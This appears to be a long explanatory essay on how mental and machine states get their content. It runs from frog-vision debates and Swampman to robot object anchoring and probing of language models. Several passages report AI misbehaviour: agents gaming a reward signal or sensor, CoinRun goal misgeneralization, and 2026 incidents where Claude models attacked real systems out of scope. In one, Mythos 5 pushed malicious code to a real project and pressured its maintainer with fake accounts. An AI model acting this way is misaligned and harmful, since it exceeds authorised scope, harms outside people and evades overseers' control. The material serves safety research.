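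In 1986, Dretske proposed that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting a thing can represent it determinately. If an animal could always learn to recognise food by another smell or sound, its state could not represent a complete list of signs instead of food, because no such list would exist. Barry Loewer objected that animals stop learning when they die, so the list is eventually complete. The proposal also fits toads badly. They prefer wormlike shapes as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before catching any prey, so this preference would involve no determinate content. Dretske later stopped requiring the ability to learn for content in general, but still required it for content that explains behaviour.

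Ruth Millikan explains what a state represents by looking at what uses it, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap represents danger. The consumer of the frog's state is the system that catches prey, and this system helped ancestral frogs survive when what they caught was food. Millikan concludes that the state represents frog food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. On her account, food only had to be there often enough for the system to be useful, whereas Dretske's notion of indication seems to require that it was there every time.

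It is hard to stop this content from becoming too specific. An ancestral frog didn't benefit from catching an infected fly, or from catching a healthy one beside a hungry crow, so the state might seem to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Frogs also needed oxygen and gravity, but Millikan can exclude these from the content because they don't vary with the frog's state. That reason doesn't apply to infections and crows, whose presence does vary.

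Paul Pietroski raised another difficulty with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to look for it. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads because the climbers escape. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents an absence of snorf, even in a kimu that has never seen a snorf.

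Millikan accepts this result. She argues that if a state could represent only properties that cause it, a tortoise could not represent something as food, because being nutritious is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than enjoying a colour. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk eagerly towards it. Liking red explains both behaviours, so Pietroski's description seems better.

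Karen Neander's theory implies that he is right. She holds that a state represents what the system producing it was selected to respond to, and points out that evolution can't select a system for a sensitivity it has never had. Red things affected the kimu's eyes, but the absence of snorf did not. Similarly, a frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition, so its state represents something small, dark and moving. The system also responds to light, but Neander doesn't count light as what the state represents, because responding to it was only a means of responding to the object.

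*Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, describes how she uses research on toads to argue for this content. She argues that a perceptual state must normally be sensitive to what it represents, and that the brain must be able to extract the content from what the retina supplies. This fits the way scientists study vision. But Ewert's results suggest that the content should be more exact, because a toad treats a stripe as prey or ignores it depending on which way it moves.

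On Neander's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but other behavior does count as mistaken. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Healthy toads can go wrong too. They normally snap at the front of a black stripe, but when Ewert used a white stripe on a black background, they aimed at the back and usually missed. Whatever property their state represents, it seems to get the location wrong. However, Neander offers the theory only as an account of perception. It does not extend to thoughts about future events, because those events cannot cause the thoughts.

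Fodor wanted to explain content without using evolution. Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". Cows can cause that thought only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows never did. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*, and says that a thought represents the cause on which its other causes depend. Flies make a frog snap because they are small, dark and moving. If flies were too pale to notice, the frog would ignore them but still snap at pellets. If it stopped responding to small, dark, moving things, it would ignore ordinary flies too. By this test, the frog's internal state represents something small, dark and moving.

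The same test may imply that the frog's state represents a pattern on its retina, since a dark object can affect the frog only by producing such a pattern. Fodor replies that no fixed set of retinal patterns leads people to think of horses, but a frog's reaction comes much closer to depending on a fixed set. His theory also takes the dependence between causes as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes another difficulty with Fodor's laws, which concern an "intact" perceiver. This presumably means one whose senses work properly, so he may need biological functions after all.

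Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) starts from what a system achieves. A system has a *task function* if it reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances, and does so partly because of natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival. An internal state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains the system's success. A frog succeeds when it gets fed. The correlation between its internal state and dark moving things helps explain this success only because such things are often food, so the state's content should be closer to food than to dark moving things.

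Frances Egan objects that Shea's account relies on an unacknowledged pragmatic element, and that it leaves contents with nothing to explain. Shea has replied to both criticisms. The second is more serious, because he introduces content to explain success. If a correlation and a history of feeding already explain why frogs get fed, it isn't obvious what calling the state a representation adds.

The five theories disagree about the frog as follows:

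| Theory | What fixes the content | Content of the frog's state | Is a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | what evolution or learning recruited the state to indicate | food or a small dark moving thing | unclear |
| Millikan | what the state's consumer needed in order to succeed | frog food | yes |
| Neander | what evolution selected the visual system to respond to | a small dark moving thing | no |
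| Fodor | the cause on which other causes depend | a small dark moving thing | no |
| Shea | the correlation that most directly explains success | roughly, food | yes |

### Whether natural selection can settle the matter

Fodor also argued that natural selection cannot determine what a state represents. Suppose that, where frogs evolved, all flies were small dark moving things and all small dark moving things were flies. A frog that snapped at one would always be snapping at the other, and would eat equally well under either description. Biologists could call its visual system a detector of flies or of small dark moving things, and nothing in the frog's history would show that either description was wrong.

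The usual reply is that selection depends on what causes an animal to survive. Every heart that pumps also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so evolution selected hearts for pumping. Two properties can always occur together and still have different effects. In Fodor's own example, any creature with a heart also has a kidney, but the two organs do different jobs. If two properties had exactly the same effects, one could argue that they were a single property with two names.

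This answers Fodor's original charge, but Neander pointed out a further difficulty. A gene might change an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then live on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, so it is healthier and has more young. Each of these effects helps the gene spread. In the same way, a frog's visual system detected dark moving things and so helped the frog catch food, and it was selected for both. The difficulty would remain even if many dark moving things weren't food. A theory therefore needs another principle to choose between the effects, such as Millikan's emphasis on the consumer or Neander's on sensitivity. Nicholas Agar avoids choosing and says the state represents small, dark, moving food.

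*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the indeterminacy problem, and calls it one of the main reasons people think the whole project might be doomed. Daniel Dennett, however, sees no harm in indeterminate content, and David Papineau accepts it for creatures whose minds aren't organised into beliefs and desires. Bergman, who calls this position *indeterminacy realism*, compares it with accepting that some words are vague, and argues that the indeterminacy needn't extend to people's beliefs.

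It seems right to accept some indeterminacy in what the frog's internal state represents. To explain why its tongue moves, a biologist needs to know that the object is small, dark and moving. To explain why frogs with such tongues survive, the biologist needs to know that the object is usually food. Neither explanation requires the frog to distinguish food from other small, dark, moving things. Ben, who took a metal cupboard for a heater, is different because he would correct himself when he got closer. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner proposes that content depends on how an agent can detect its errors and represent things better in future. He thinks it is hard for theories based on an agent's past to allow for mistakes while keeping content determinate.

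### Does a frog believe anything?

A frog's state might represent something without being a belief. Philosophers usually discuss this with Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat up a tree and keeps barking after the cat has slipped away. Donald Davidson denied that the dog could believe the cat is up the tree, although it is natural to say that it does. He thought that a belief gets its content from its place among many others, so nobody can believe anything about a cat without having many true beliefs about what cats are like. He also held that a believer must have the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language.

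Stich's doubt was more modest. According to Starzak and Newen's *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, he allowed that the dog might have beliefs, but argued that people share too few of them to say what they are. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, thinks experiments can overcome this problem. Researchers can find out which differences a dog notices, then describe its beliefs at length, leaving out whatever "squirrel" suggests only to people. Ewert's description of prey as longer in the direction of movement than across it is a good example, since it doesn't assume that toads know what a worm is.

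Starzak and Newen suggest that beliefs are states that carry information without being tied to one kind of behaviour. An animal can combine them with other information and with different desires. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest, but the smell of oleic acid is enough to trigger this, so there is no reason to credit them with beliefs about death. Piping plovers are more flexible. They pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from their nests, and can learn that a particular person is harmless. But when a plover with a nest nearby identifies a predator, it always puts on the same display. Millikan calls states like these *pushmi-pullyu* representations, because they describe a situation and direct a response at the same time.

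On this account, a state can be more or less like a belief, which seems more useful than a yes or no answer. Kermit's state is close to a pushmi-pullyu representation, since it makes him strike whenever he is hungry. Toads are a little more flexible, since they respond less to prey in the mating season and will walk round a fence to reach something on the other side. Toads fed by hand can also learn to treat the hand as prey, although, as with the plover, this changes what triggers the response more than the response itself.

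Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, argues instead that the most basic beliefs have no content. On his view, an animal's belief can be directed at a situation without representing it in a way that is true or false. Hutto accepts that evolution may determine what a frog's state is aimed at, but says it can't determine how the frog thinks of its target. He takes this to be Fodor's real point, which the reply about hearts and thumping doesn't address. Tamar Gendler calls the frog's state an *alief* instead of a belief, and says its content combines a small black object, an attraction to it as food and a movement of the tongue. Hutto responds that this still leaves the question of where that content comes from.

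Hutto's view would help explain some puzzling human behaviour. A man may sincerely believe that people of all races deserve equal respect, but react differently to black and white faces. According to Hutto, the man's belief about equal respect has content and conflicts with a more basic belief that has none, so he doesn't hold two contradictory opinions. This view would also explain why argument alone often fails to change such reactions.

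But Hutto asks for more than Millikan and Neander try to provide. They are explaining what a state refers to, not how the animal thinks of it. If Kermit's state is aimed at food on his right and there is only a pellet there, the error looks very much like a false belief. Hutto could call it a failed response, but would then have to explain how a failed response differs from a false belief. The frog's lack of structure matters more for Singh and Asher's logic. Their Content test could still apply to Kermit, since something of the relevant kind either is or isn't on his right, but their Honesty test would have hardly any structure to compare.

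People's attitudes create the opposite problem, because they are too varied for selection to explain directly. Papineau proposes that a desire represents the effect for which selection favoured it, and that a belief represents the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the desire. If wanting food makes a woman go to the fridge, she believes that there is food in it. Suppose she also wants to wear two carrots as horns and dance around a magnolia tree. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire. Papineau can say that the desire gets its content from simpler ideas of trees, carrots and dancing, but its content then depends on how those ideas combine as well as on their history.

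### Swampman

If content depends on history, an exact physical copy of a person might have no thoughts. In 1987, Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp came together by pure chance to form such a copy of him. This Swampman behaves so much like Davidson that his friends notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped Swampman, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories his states don't represent anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, in which the Swampman case was the most important reason for rejecting such theories.

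Everyone can agree that Swampman, like the copies in Stich's examples, only seems to remember a past. Davidson thought that content depended on history, though not on natural selection. People are troubled by the result that when Swampman looks at a frog and thinks "that is green", his thought is neither true nor false.

Dretske replies by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on the copy's "fuel gauge" doesn't move as the tank empties. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody made it to measure fuel. Dretske thinks that calling it broken is the same mistake as attributing thoughts to Swampman. One can accept his conclusion about the car and still doubt the comparison, because a person seems to have experiences and a fuel gauge doesn't. If experiences depend only on the present state of the brain, Swampman can have a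 sensation of red. It will then presumably seem to him that something is red, and this seeming appears to have content. Dretske avoids the problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, which many people will find even harder to believe than that he has no thoughts.

Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions can't reveal the nature of thought any more than they revealed the nature of water. XYZ looks like water but isn't, and Swampman could likewise seem to have thoughts without having any. This reply would be strong if we already knew that history gives ordinary creatures' states their content, as we know that chemical composition makes something water. The disagreement over the frog shows that nobody has established this yet.

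Fodor has criticised historical theories because he thinks science should classify things by their causal powers, which Swampman shares with Davidson. But biologists also classify things by their history. They still call an organ a kidney after it fails and loses a healthy kidney's powers. Fodor's own theory depends on what would cause a thought now, so it allows Swampman to have thoughts about frogs from the start.

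On Shea's theory, Swampman's states begin to represent things once he has dealt with his surroundings for a while. Suppose he appears beside Ann's dry well, walks to the next village and fills a bucket. The first time, his brain leads him to water only by an extraordinary coincidence. If he makes the same trip every day for a month, his states acquire a history of their own, and the water he has drunk helps to explain why he is still alive and still making the trip.

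## Building agents whose states refer to the right things

A newly built robot, like Swampman, has no history of its own, but its designers can decide what its states should be about. If they connect a register to one battery, they can specify that the register represents that battery's charge, as in the situated-automata approach. It is harder to build a robot that can form an intention about one particular cup it has never seen. The two main approaches have been to let the robot's location and activity determine which cup it means, and to have the robot keep a record of the cup and match it against what it sees.

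### Letting the surroundings supply the referent

In the video game Pengo, bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks and kill it if they get close enough. The penguin and the bees can both kick blocks, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) describe a program that plays this game without an explicit model of the world.

A conventional program might give every object a permanent name and record that block-213 is next to bee-23. The university course notes *Situated Activity* contrast such records with those of the program Pengi, which depend on the situation and the agent. Pengi represents things in terms such as "the bee that is chasing me" and "the block I am pushing". Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this *deictic representation*. It picks things out by their relation to the agent and their role in what it is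 doing, without tracking which object is which.

If one bee gives up the chase and another takes over, "the bee that is chasing me" now refers to the new bee, although nothing in the program has to change. Like Kermit's visual state, the representation has one meaning and many possible contents. Simple rules using such representations can produce long stretches of sensible behaviour. Suppose a penguin follows two rules from the course notes, running away when something is chasing it and kicking through a wall if it runs into one. It may run and kick many times in a row, even though neither rule includes repetition.

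Agre thinks keeping track of objects' identities is "almost always a hindrance and hardly ever a help". This is right for the penguin, since any bee that gets close is deadly, whether or not it is the bee from a minute ago. It is less convincing for a robot that has to bring Ann her own cup, because "the cup in front of me" fits whichever cup is there.

People can make such tasks easier by keeping their surroundings in order. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill argue that a description of an agent's environment should include the conventions and regularities that agents maintain, because these reduce what an agent has to compute. For example, if Ann always hangs her cup on the left-hand hook, a robot that can represent only "the cup on the left-hand hook" will bring her the correct cup, as long as nobody else has hung a different one there.

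### Finding, tracking and reacquiring an object

The roboticists Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti developed the other approach in a series of papers that began in 2000. They define *perceptual anchoring* as creating and maintaining the link between symbols and sensor data that refer to the same physical object. An anchor in their sense is a function of time, which gives three things at each moment t:

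- α(t) = (symbol, percept, signature)

The symbol is the robot's planning program's name for an object, such as "cup-1". The percept is a piece of sensor data that the robot treats as coming from one object, such as a patch of a camera image. The signature is the robot's estimate of the object's observable properties. When the object is out of view, there is no percept, but the symbol and signature remain. The robot also needs a rule that connects words with measurements, such as one that matches "white" to a certain range of colour values.

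Three operations create and maintain anchors:

- **Find** looks for a percept that fits the description attached to a symbol, and takes the signature from that percept.
- **Track** updates the anchor while the object stays in view, by predicting its next appearance and matching the prediction to new data.
- **Reacquire** restores the percept after a gap, by predicting how the object should look now and searching for a match.

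Coradeschi and Saffiotti use "anchor" in a narrower sense than the one that applies to Ann and her well. Their anchor connects a symbol with a percept, and both are inside the robot. The percept comes from a particular cup only because light from that cup reached the camera. Their anchor therefore resembles Kamp's internal anchor, and the external one still has to come from the world.

### Two identical cups

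Suppose two identical cups stand on Ann's kitchen table. Ann has been drinking from cup A, on the left, and Beth from cup B, on the right. Ann asks her robot to refill her cup, and it forms the intention to refill cup-1, which it has anchored to a percept of A. While the robot is fetching a jug, Beth moves both cups to wipe the table and puts them back the other way round.

| Moment | Symbol | Percept | Signature | Source of the percept |
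|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot looks at the table | cup-1 | left-hand patch of image | white, 9 cm tall, on the left | A |
| Robot fetches the jug | cup-1 | none | white, 9 cm tall, on the left | none |
| Robot looks back | cup-1 | left-hand patch of image | white, 9 cm tall, on the left | B |

The cup on the left looks just as the robot predicted, so Reacquire succeeds and the robot fills Beth's cup. If Beth had left the cups alone, the robot's internal structure would have been the same at every stage, and it would have filled the correct cup.

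The intention ends up being about the wrong cup, but theories differ about when this happens. If "cup-1" means "the cup on the left", as it might in a program like Pengi, the intention came to be about B as soon as Beth put the cups down. If the symbol refers to the source of the robot's information, the intention was still about A while the robot's back was turned. When the robot looked back, it added information about B to a record that came from A, much as Kamp and Learnihan Sylvester once combined information about two musicians called John Williams. The longer the robot deals with B, the stronger the case for saying that "cup-1" refers to B, as "water" came to refer to XYZ after Oscar's years on Twin Earth.

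The account based on sources explains the mistake better. If the robot already intended to fill B when it turned round, it did what it intended, and its only fault was that its intention no longer matched Ann's request. If it still intended to fill A, it picked out the wrong object, which is how Ann would describe the mistake.

To tell which cup is Ann's, the robot would have to watch the table, mark her cup or ask her. Better image matching wouldn't help, because the cups look the same. Coradeschi, Saffiotti and their colleagues later had robots plan how to gather more information when several objects fitted a description. But the robot in Ann's kitchen has no reason to do this, since only one cup is where it expects hers to be.

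Many newer robots learn to act directly from images and have no list of symbols, but they too need to keep track of particular things. *SAM2Act* (Fang et al., 2025) tested a simulated robot arm on tasks such as moving a block to the middle of a table, pressing a button and putting the block back where it started. Once the block is in the middle, the table looks the same wherever the block came from. The robot can't work out from the current image where to return it, so the researchers gave it a memory of earlier observations. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov et al., 2025) includes a version of the shell game, in which a robot has to remember which cup is covering a ball. Memory solves these problems because the robot saw what it needed to know, but it wouldn't reveal that Beth had swapped the cups.

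### A robot that resolves its own anchors

A robot given a request like Ann's has to work out which object the words refer to. Pross's *Metalanguage dynamics* extends discourse representation theory to do this, and combines it with branching futures, as Singh and Asher had done. In Pross's example, a man called Fred and a robot called Clara sit at a table with a wooden cube, a slat and a screw on it, and Fred says "Give me the cube".

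Clara represents the request with a DRS in which the discourse referent q stands for the cube. At first q has an unresolved anchor, which Pross writes as a question mark, with an arrow over it to show that "the" requires a unique referent. Clara also has a model of the situation, which its object-recognition system has filled with three items: a (a cube), b (a slat) and c (a screw). In outline, it then proceeds as follows:

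1. It finds that a is the only item in the model that fits "cube", and anchors q to a.
2. It checks whether the DRS is true in the model. It isn't, because the model contains no future in which Fred is given a.
3. It adds such a future to the model, using a stored plan for "give", and adds the plan to its intentions.
4. It grasps the cube and releases it into Fred's hand, and the model records the result.
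5. The DRS is now true in the model, so Clara has carried out the request.

In ordinary logic, one checks a sentence against a fixed model. Clara can also treat a sentence as an instruction to change the model to match it, which captures the direction of fit of a request. If a request mentions a cube and nothing in the model matches "cube", Clara stops interpreting the request but can resume later.

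But Clara anchors q to an item in its own model, not to the wooden cube. Pross leaves out the distinction between internal and external anchors here because it would require an account of symbol grounding and object recognition. If the recognition system misidentified the slat as a cube, Clara would hand over the slat and evaluate the DRS as true. Clara would also evaluate the DRS as true if the system reported that Fred was holding the cube when he had dropped it.

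### Goals about the world and goals about a signal

Clara's mistake raises the question of what a robot's goal is about. Suppose that an engineer builds a robot to fill Ann's bucket and puts a float in the bucket to detect the water level. The robot could have either of two goals:

- **world-directed:** that the bucket is full
- **signal-directed:** that the float sensor reads "full"

As long as the float works, both goals lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs if the robot discovers that it can lift the float with a finger, because this fulfils the signal-directed goal but leaves the bucket empty.

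The signal-directed goal doesn't require the robot's state to be connected to Ann's bucket. If someone moved the float to Beth's bucket, the robot could fulfil this goal without doing anything for Ann. Such a goal is close to narrow content, because internally identical robots share it wherever they are, except that each robot's goal concerns its own sensor. A goal about Ann's bucket requires something that connects the robot's state with that bucket.

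In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined giving a very capable agent a "delusion box" that lets it alter its own observations. They argued that an agent that maximised a reward signal would use the box to give itself the best possible signal. An agent whose goal was to gain knowledge would have no reason to do this, because the box would stop it from learning about the world.

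Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent infer a model of its environment and that designers define its goal over that model. Such an agent can predict that lifting the float will leave the bucket empty, so it has no reason to lift it. This handles the float problem well, but the goal now concerns whatever the "bucket" part of the model represents. The designer still has to make sure that this is Ann's bucket, and the swapped cups show how that can go wrong.

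### The coin at the end of the level

When an agent learns by trial and error, nobody writes its goal into it. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles, and the agent that controls it receives a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so the goals "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fitted the training equally well.

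The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Touching the coin would have given them the reward signal, so they hadn't been aiming at that signal. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are both goals about the game world, so ensuring that an agent's goal is about the world doesn't settle which part of the world it is about.

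The case resembles the dispute over whether a frog's state represents food or small dark moving things, except that here the experimenters could separate the two properties and observe the result. When they moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. Whether the original agents intended to reach the end of the level or had only acquired a habit of moving right, their training had not connected their behaviour with the coin.

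Later researchers looked for remedies that need less help from the designer. Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, reported an agent that went for the coin in the changed levels without receiving any new reward information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, chose training levels by how far an agent fell short of the best possible result, which gives more weight to the rare levels where the two goals require different behaviour. If no such level appears, both goals fit the agent's experience equally well.

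### When models took real systems for simulated ones

Developers test language models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which such tests went wrong. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other people's systems.

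In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The three incidents it had studied in depth were quite different from one another.

The exercise had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real, but assumed that it was part of the task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. None of the published assessments discusses anchors, but it is reasonable to infer that the model made a mistake of reference by linking the fictional target's name in the instructions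 to the real company.

An internal research model lost contact with its assigned machine when the test environment shut the machine down. It looked for the machine, tested whether the internet around it was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring systems, which it took to be targets for other contestants, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic substituted a fictional company name, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the environment was real. Its mistaken belief therefore seems to explain much of what it did.

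The same explanation works less well for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. At one point in the replays, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, rising to 88% when the signs of reality were clearer. But it went on acting outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. It stopped continuing by the same route when told plainly that it had reached a live host on the public internet, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

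A separate incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

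The model apparently mistook the developers for part of the exercise, but it did not simply think that the whole internet was fake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was probably real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether this belief caused the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue and counted both attempted attacks and preparations for one.

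This information did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly after about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced attacks to three in 25 runs.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it, just as Ben stops trying to turn off the heater once he sees that it is a cupboard. The edits may not have corrected the belief, since the model sometimes still wrote that the maintainer was simulated. In that case, we need to explain why the belief hardly responded to evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer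 was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 had searched for projects that matched the theme of the exercise, and then treated the match as a sign that the project belonged to the exercise.

They conclude that the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect. But a mistaken belief that persists because it is convenient can't fully explain what the model did.

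It is unclear why a flat statement stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route in Anthropic's replay but 16 edits did not stop it in AISI's. The placement of the information may be part of the reason. Anthropic found that a reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI put its corrections in a summary, where they may have had less influence as the model continued. The two replays also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

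The replays are also hard to interpret because a model that takes a replay for a simulation is correct. AISI also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

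The idea of an anchor helps to separate two mistakes in the AISI case, although this too is an inference. Mythos 5 had read about a particular person and was sending them messages. Recanati holds that such contact fixes what a thought is about even when the description is wrong. On this view, Mythos 5's plans were about a real maintainer, and its first mistake was to describe that maintainer as simulated. Its second was to treat the maintainer as part of a task that concerned a practice network. In the replays, correcting the description had little effect, while an explicit ban had a large one.

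Designers therefore shouldn't rely on a model's description of its target to keep it within bounds. In the incidents at Anthropic, the instructions did not state which systems were in scope. A list of permitted targets would have helped, but since Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit ban, the test environment also has to block connections to everything else. This works like Ann's habit of hanging her cup on the left-hand hook. If a model can reach only the practice machines, whatever it takes to be its target will be one of them.

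## Reading beliefs and intentions in language models

In the replays of the 2026 incidents, researchers tested what models believed by changing what the models read and observing what they did next. Researchers can also record every number a model computes, which nobody can do with a human brain. Such a record would in principle be enough to work out what a model believed and intended if internal structure alone fixed content. But if content also depends on anchors, two copies of a model could have identical records and still have beliefs about different things, like Ann and Beth at their wells.

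### Probes and interventions

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. Many layers then adjust these lists and mix in information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the result to compute the probability of each possible next token. The intermediate numbers it computes are called its *activations*.

A *probe* is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's activations alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then used probes to tell from its activations which squares held black tiles. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and observe the effect. When Li's team changed the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that fit a board with a white tile on that square.

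Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects these methods with two ideas about content. Probes test for *information*, a correlation between a state and some condition in the world, and interventions test for *use*, or what the state causes. Rosenschein's account of machines relied on information, while Israel also asked what a frog's visual state makes the frog do.

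Used on its own, a probe can mislead by finding information that the model never uses, and an intervention can mislead by changing less than it seems to. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would have done both.

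### How models keep a character's belief apart from the facts

After reading "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", many language models can correctly answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup's actual colour. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used interventions to find out how in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. A model might store "blue" with a label marking it as Anna's belief, or it might store the colour without a label and select the right colour only when it reaches the question.

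The researchers studied openly available models with 7 or 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. Smaller models were unreliable at working out what a character believed. The sentences came in random order, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour it had read. They then looked for a small component of the activations that controlled the answer. They copied this component from a run with one colour into a run with another, and checked whether the answer changed to the colour from the first run.

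The component that controlled answers about Anna's belief controlled answers about the real cup almost as well. Steele and colleagues call it the *value slot*. It holds a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is a fact or only what Anna believes.

A different component, which the researchers call a *router*, makes this selection at the end of the question. To test it, they copied it from a text about another object in a third colour. In every case, the model switched its answer to the colour that Anna believed the original cup to be. If the router had carried a colour, the model would have answered with the third one. A separate router switched answers from Anna's belief to the facts.

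| Model | Effect of the value slot on the other question | Effect of a router on the wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | up to 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | up to 1% |

The percentages compare each effect with the component's effect on the question it was meant to control. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 during an ordinary run cut the model's correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, which is good evidence that the model relies on the router.

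In one Qwen model, a probe on the activations at the colour word could perfectly distinguish whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the value slot doesn't use this information to keep the two answers apart, so a probe alone would have given a different impression.

The researchers also tested beliefs that the text didn't state. If Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, the model should infer that Carol thinks it is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. A component identified using stated beliefs had most of its usual effect on inferred ones, so the models seem to store both in much the same form.

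These results are strong evidence of internal structure, although they come from short texts built on a few templates, and one check on the router experiment failed for the Qwen models. In the notation of discourse representation theory, the models represent the condition "blue(x)" separately from whatever assigns it to Anna's belief.

The experiment doesn't show what x refers to, and in these texts x refers to nothing, because Anna and the cup don't exist. If two people typed the same sentences about real cups in different kitchens, the value slot and the router could be in the same states for both. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs.

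If they are, it is not obvious whose beliefs they are. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained on texts by many people learns to represent the beliefs of whoever probably wrote the passage it is given, and need not have beliefs of its own. To demonstrate this, he trained a small network on 10,000 documents by three types of imaginary author. One type accepted one set of statements, another accepted a different set, and the third accepted both. A probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy, although the training documents never mentioned it. Companies now train models to answer as a single assistant, which should make their answers more consistent. But a probe that finds "the cup is blue" might still be detecting the belief of Anna, the assistant, or whoever wrote a quoted document.

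### When Paris competes with New York

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied states that are more plausibly the model's own. They gave models a false statement, such as "According to the BBC, the capital of France is New York", and then asked for the capital of France. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer, and the researchers tracked how strongly its activations represented each city.

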